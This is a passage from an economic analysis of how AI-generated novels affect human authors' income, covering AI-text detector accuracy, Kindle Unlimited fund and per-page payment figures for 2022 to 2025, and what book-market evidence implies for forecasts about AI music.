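AI text that detectors miss is a bigger problem for the claim that human authors earn less. Pangram reports missing 0.14% of AI texts, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews, notes that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. Suppose human novels earned $1,000 each at launch in both 2023 and 2025, but a tenth of the 2025 books labelled human were undetected AI novels that earned $500. The average revenue of books labelled human would fall by 5%, even though human novels earned as much as before.

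Reimers and Waldfogel's data allow two checks of Pangram's accuracy. Pangram found almost no AI in books from 2020 to 2022, when there was little to find, so it rarely mistakes human prose for AI in a short preview. And if all growth in releases since 2022 came from AI, AI books would have made up 58% of releases in 2025, close to the 53% that Pangram detected. Pangram could still have missed AI-written books whose producers revised them to avoid detection.

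Suspicion of AI use can also cost an author income directly, whether or not it is correct. In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the US release of the horror novel *Shy Girl* over allegations of AI use, which its author denied (Rogelberg, 2026, *They're likely to get squeezed*).

### The Kindle Unlimited fund

Kindle Unlimited resembles a music royalty pool, except that the fund isn't a fixed share of revenue. Amazon reviews the fund's size each month to keep the programme attractive to authors. It can therefore choose whether to add money to offset the share that goes to AI books.

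The marketing company Written Word Media publishes the size of the fund and an estimated US payment per page. Dividing one by the other gives a rough number of pages read, since the fund covers all countries:

| | First half of 2022 | First half of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | $251m | $340m | +35% |
| US payment per page | 0.446 cents | 0.428 cents | −4% |
| Pages read | about 56bn | about 80bn | +41% |

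An author with as many readers as before earned 4% less per page, and the loss was larger after inflation. The author of a 300-page novel now earns about $1.28 each time a subscriber finishes it.

Nobody outside Amazon knows how many of the pages came from AI books. If their share was 12%, matching their share of launch sales in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, other books received about $299m, 19% more than in 2022. Other authors' combined income would have fallen below its 2022 level only if AI books had more than 26% of pages. But the fund grew by 72% in the three years to 2022. If it had kept growing at that pace, it would have reached $433m, and $299m is 31% less than that. The earlier growth included the pandemic, when people had more time to read, so the $433m baseline is probably too high.

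The fund has probably kept growing. Amazon put authors' total earnings from the programme at $67.0m for June 2026, compared with a fund of $58.1m a year earlier, though the two figures may not cover the same payments.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the sales lead of books without AI text over AI-heavy books was about 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more Kindle Unlimited titles. A shared pool would produce this pattern, but the finding rests on a comparison of a few genres. Their data also don't separate subscription reading from purchases, so the revenue figures may value some borrowed books at full price.

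### Consequences for forecasts in other media

Book sales show that AI works can gain a substantial share of a market within about three years. By mid-2026, AI-heavy books had about 20% of sales among recent self-published fiction, the same share of streaming revenue that PMP Strategy expected AI music to reach in 2028. On Deezer, AI tracks get only 1–3% of streams. The difference is partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, whereas Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to it but doesn't tell buyers.

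A forecaster who applied the 20% to a whole industry would overstate the loss, because the figure covers only recent self-published releases. If those made up a third of a market, 20% of them would be less than 7% of the total. The same correction applies to music.

The book evidence also doesn't establish the displacement rate. PMP Strategy's streaming forecast implies a rate of 0.88 and Reimers and Waldfogel's main estimate uses 0.44, but both figures come from assumptions. Chakrabarty and colleagues can't measure the rate because their sample doesn't show what readers would otherwise have spent on older books.

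The evidence on the direction of change is better. In Reimers and Waldfogel's smaller sample of eight book categories, AI books released in 2023 drew about 89% fewer ratings than human-written ones, and those released in 2025 drew about 78% fewer. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the improvement within individual authors' work to better software, not practice. Losses measured on books from 2023 to 2025 may therefore underestimate losses in 2028, even if today's estimates are correct.
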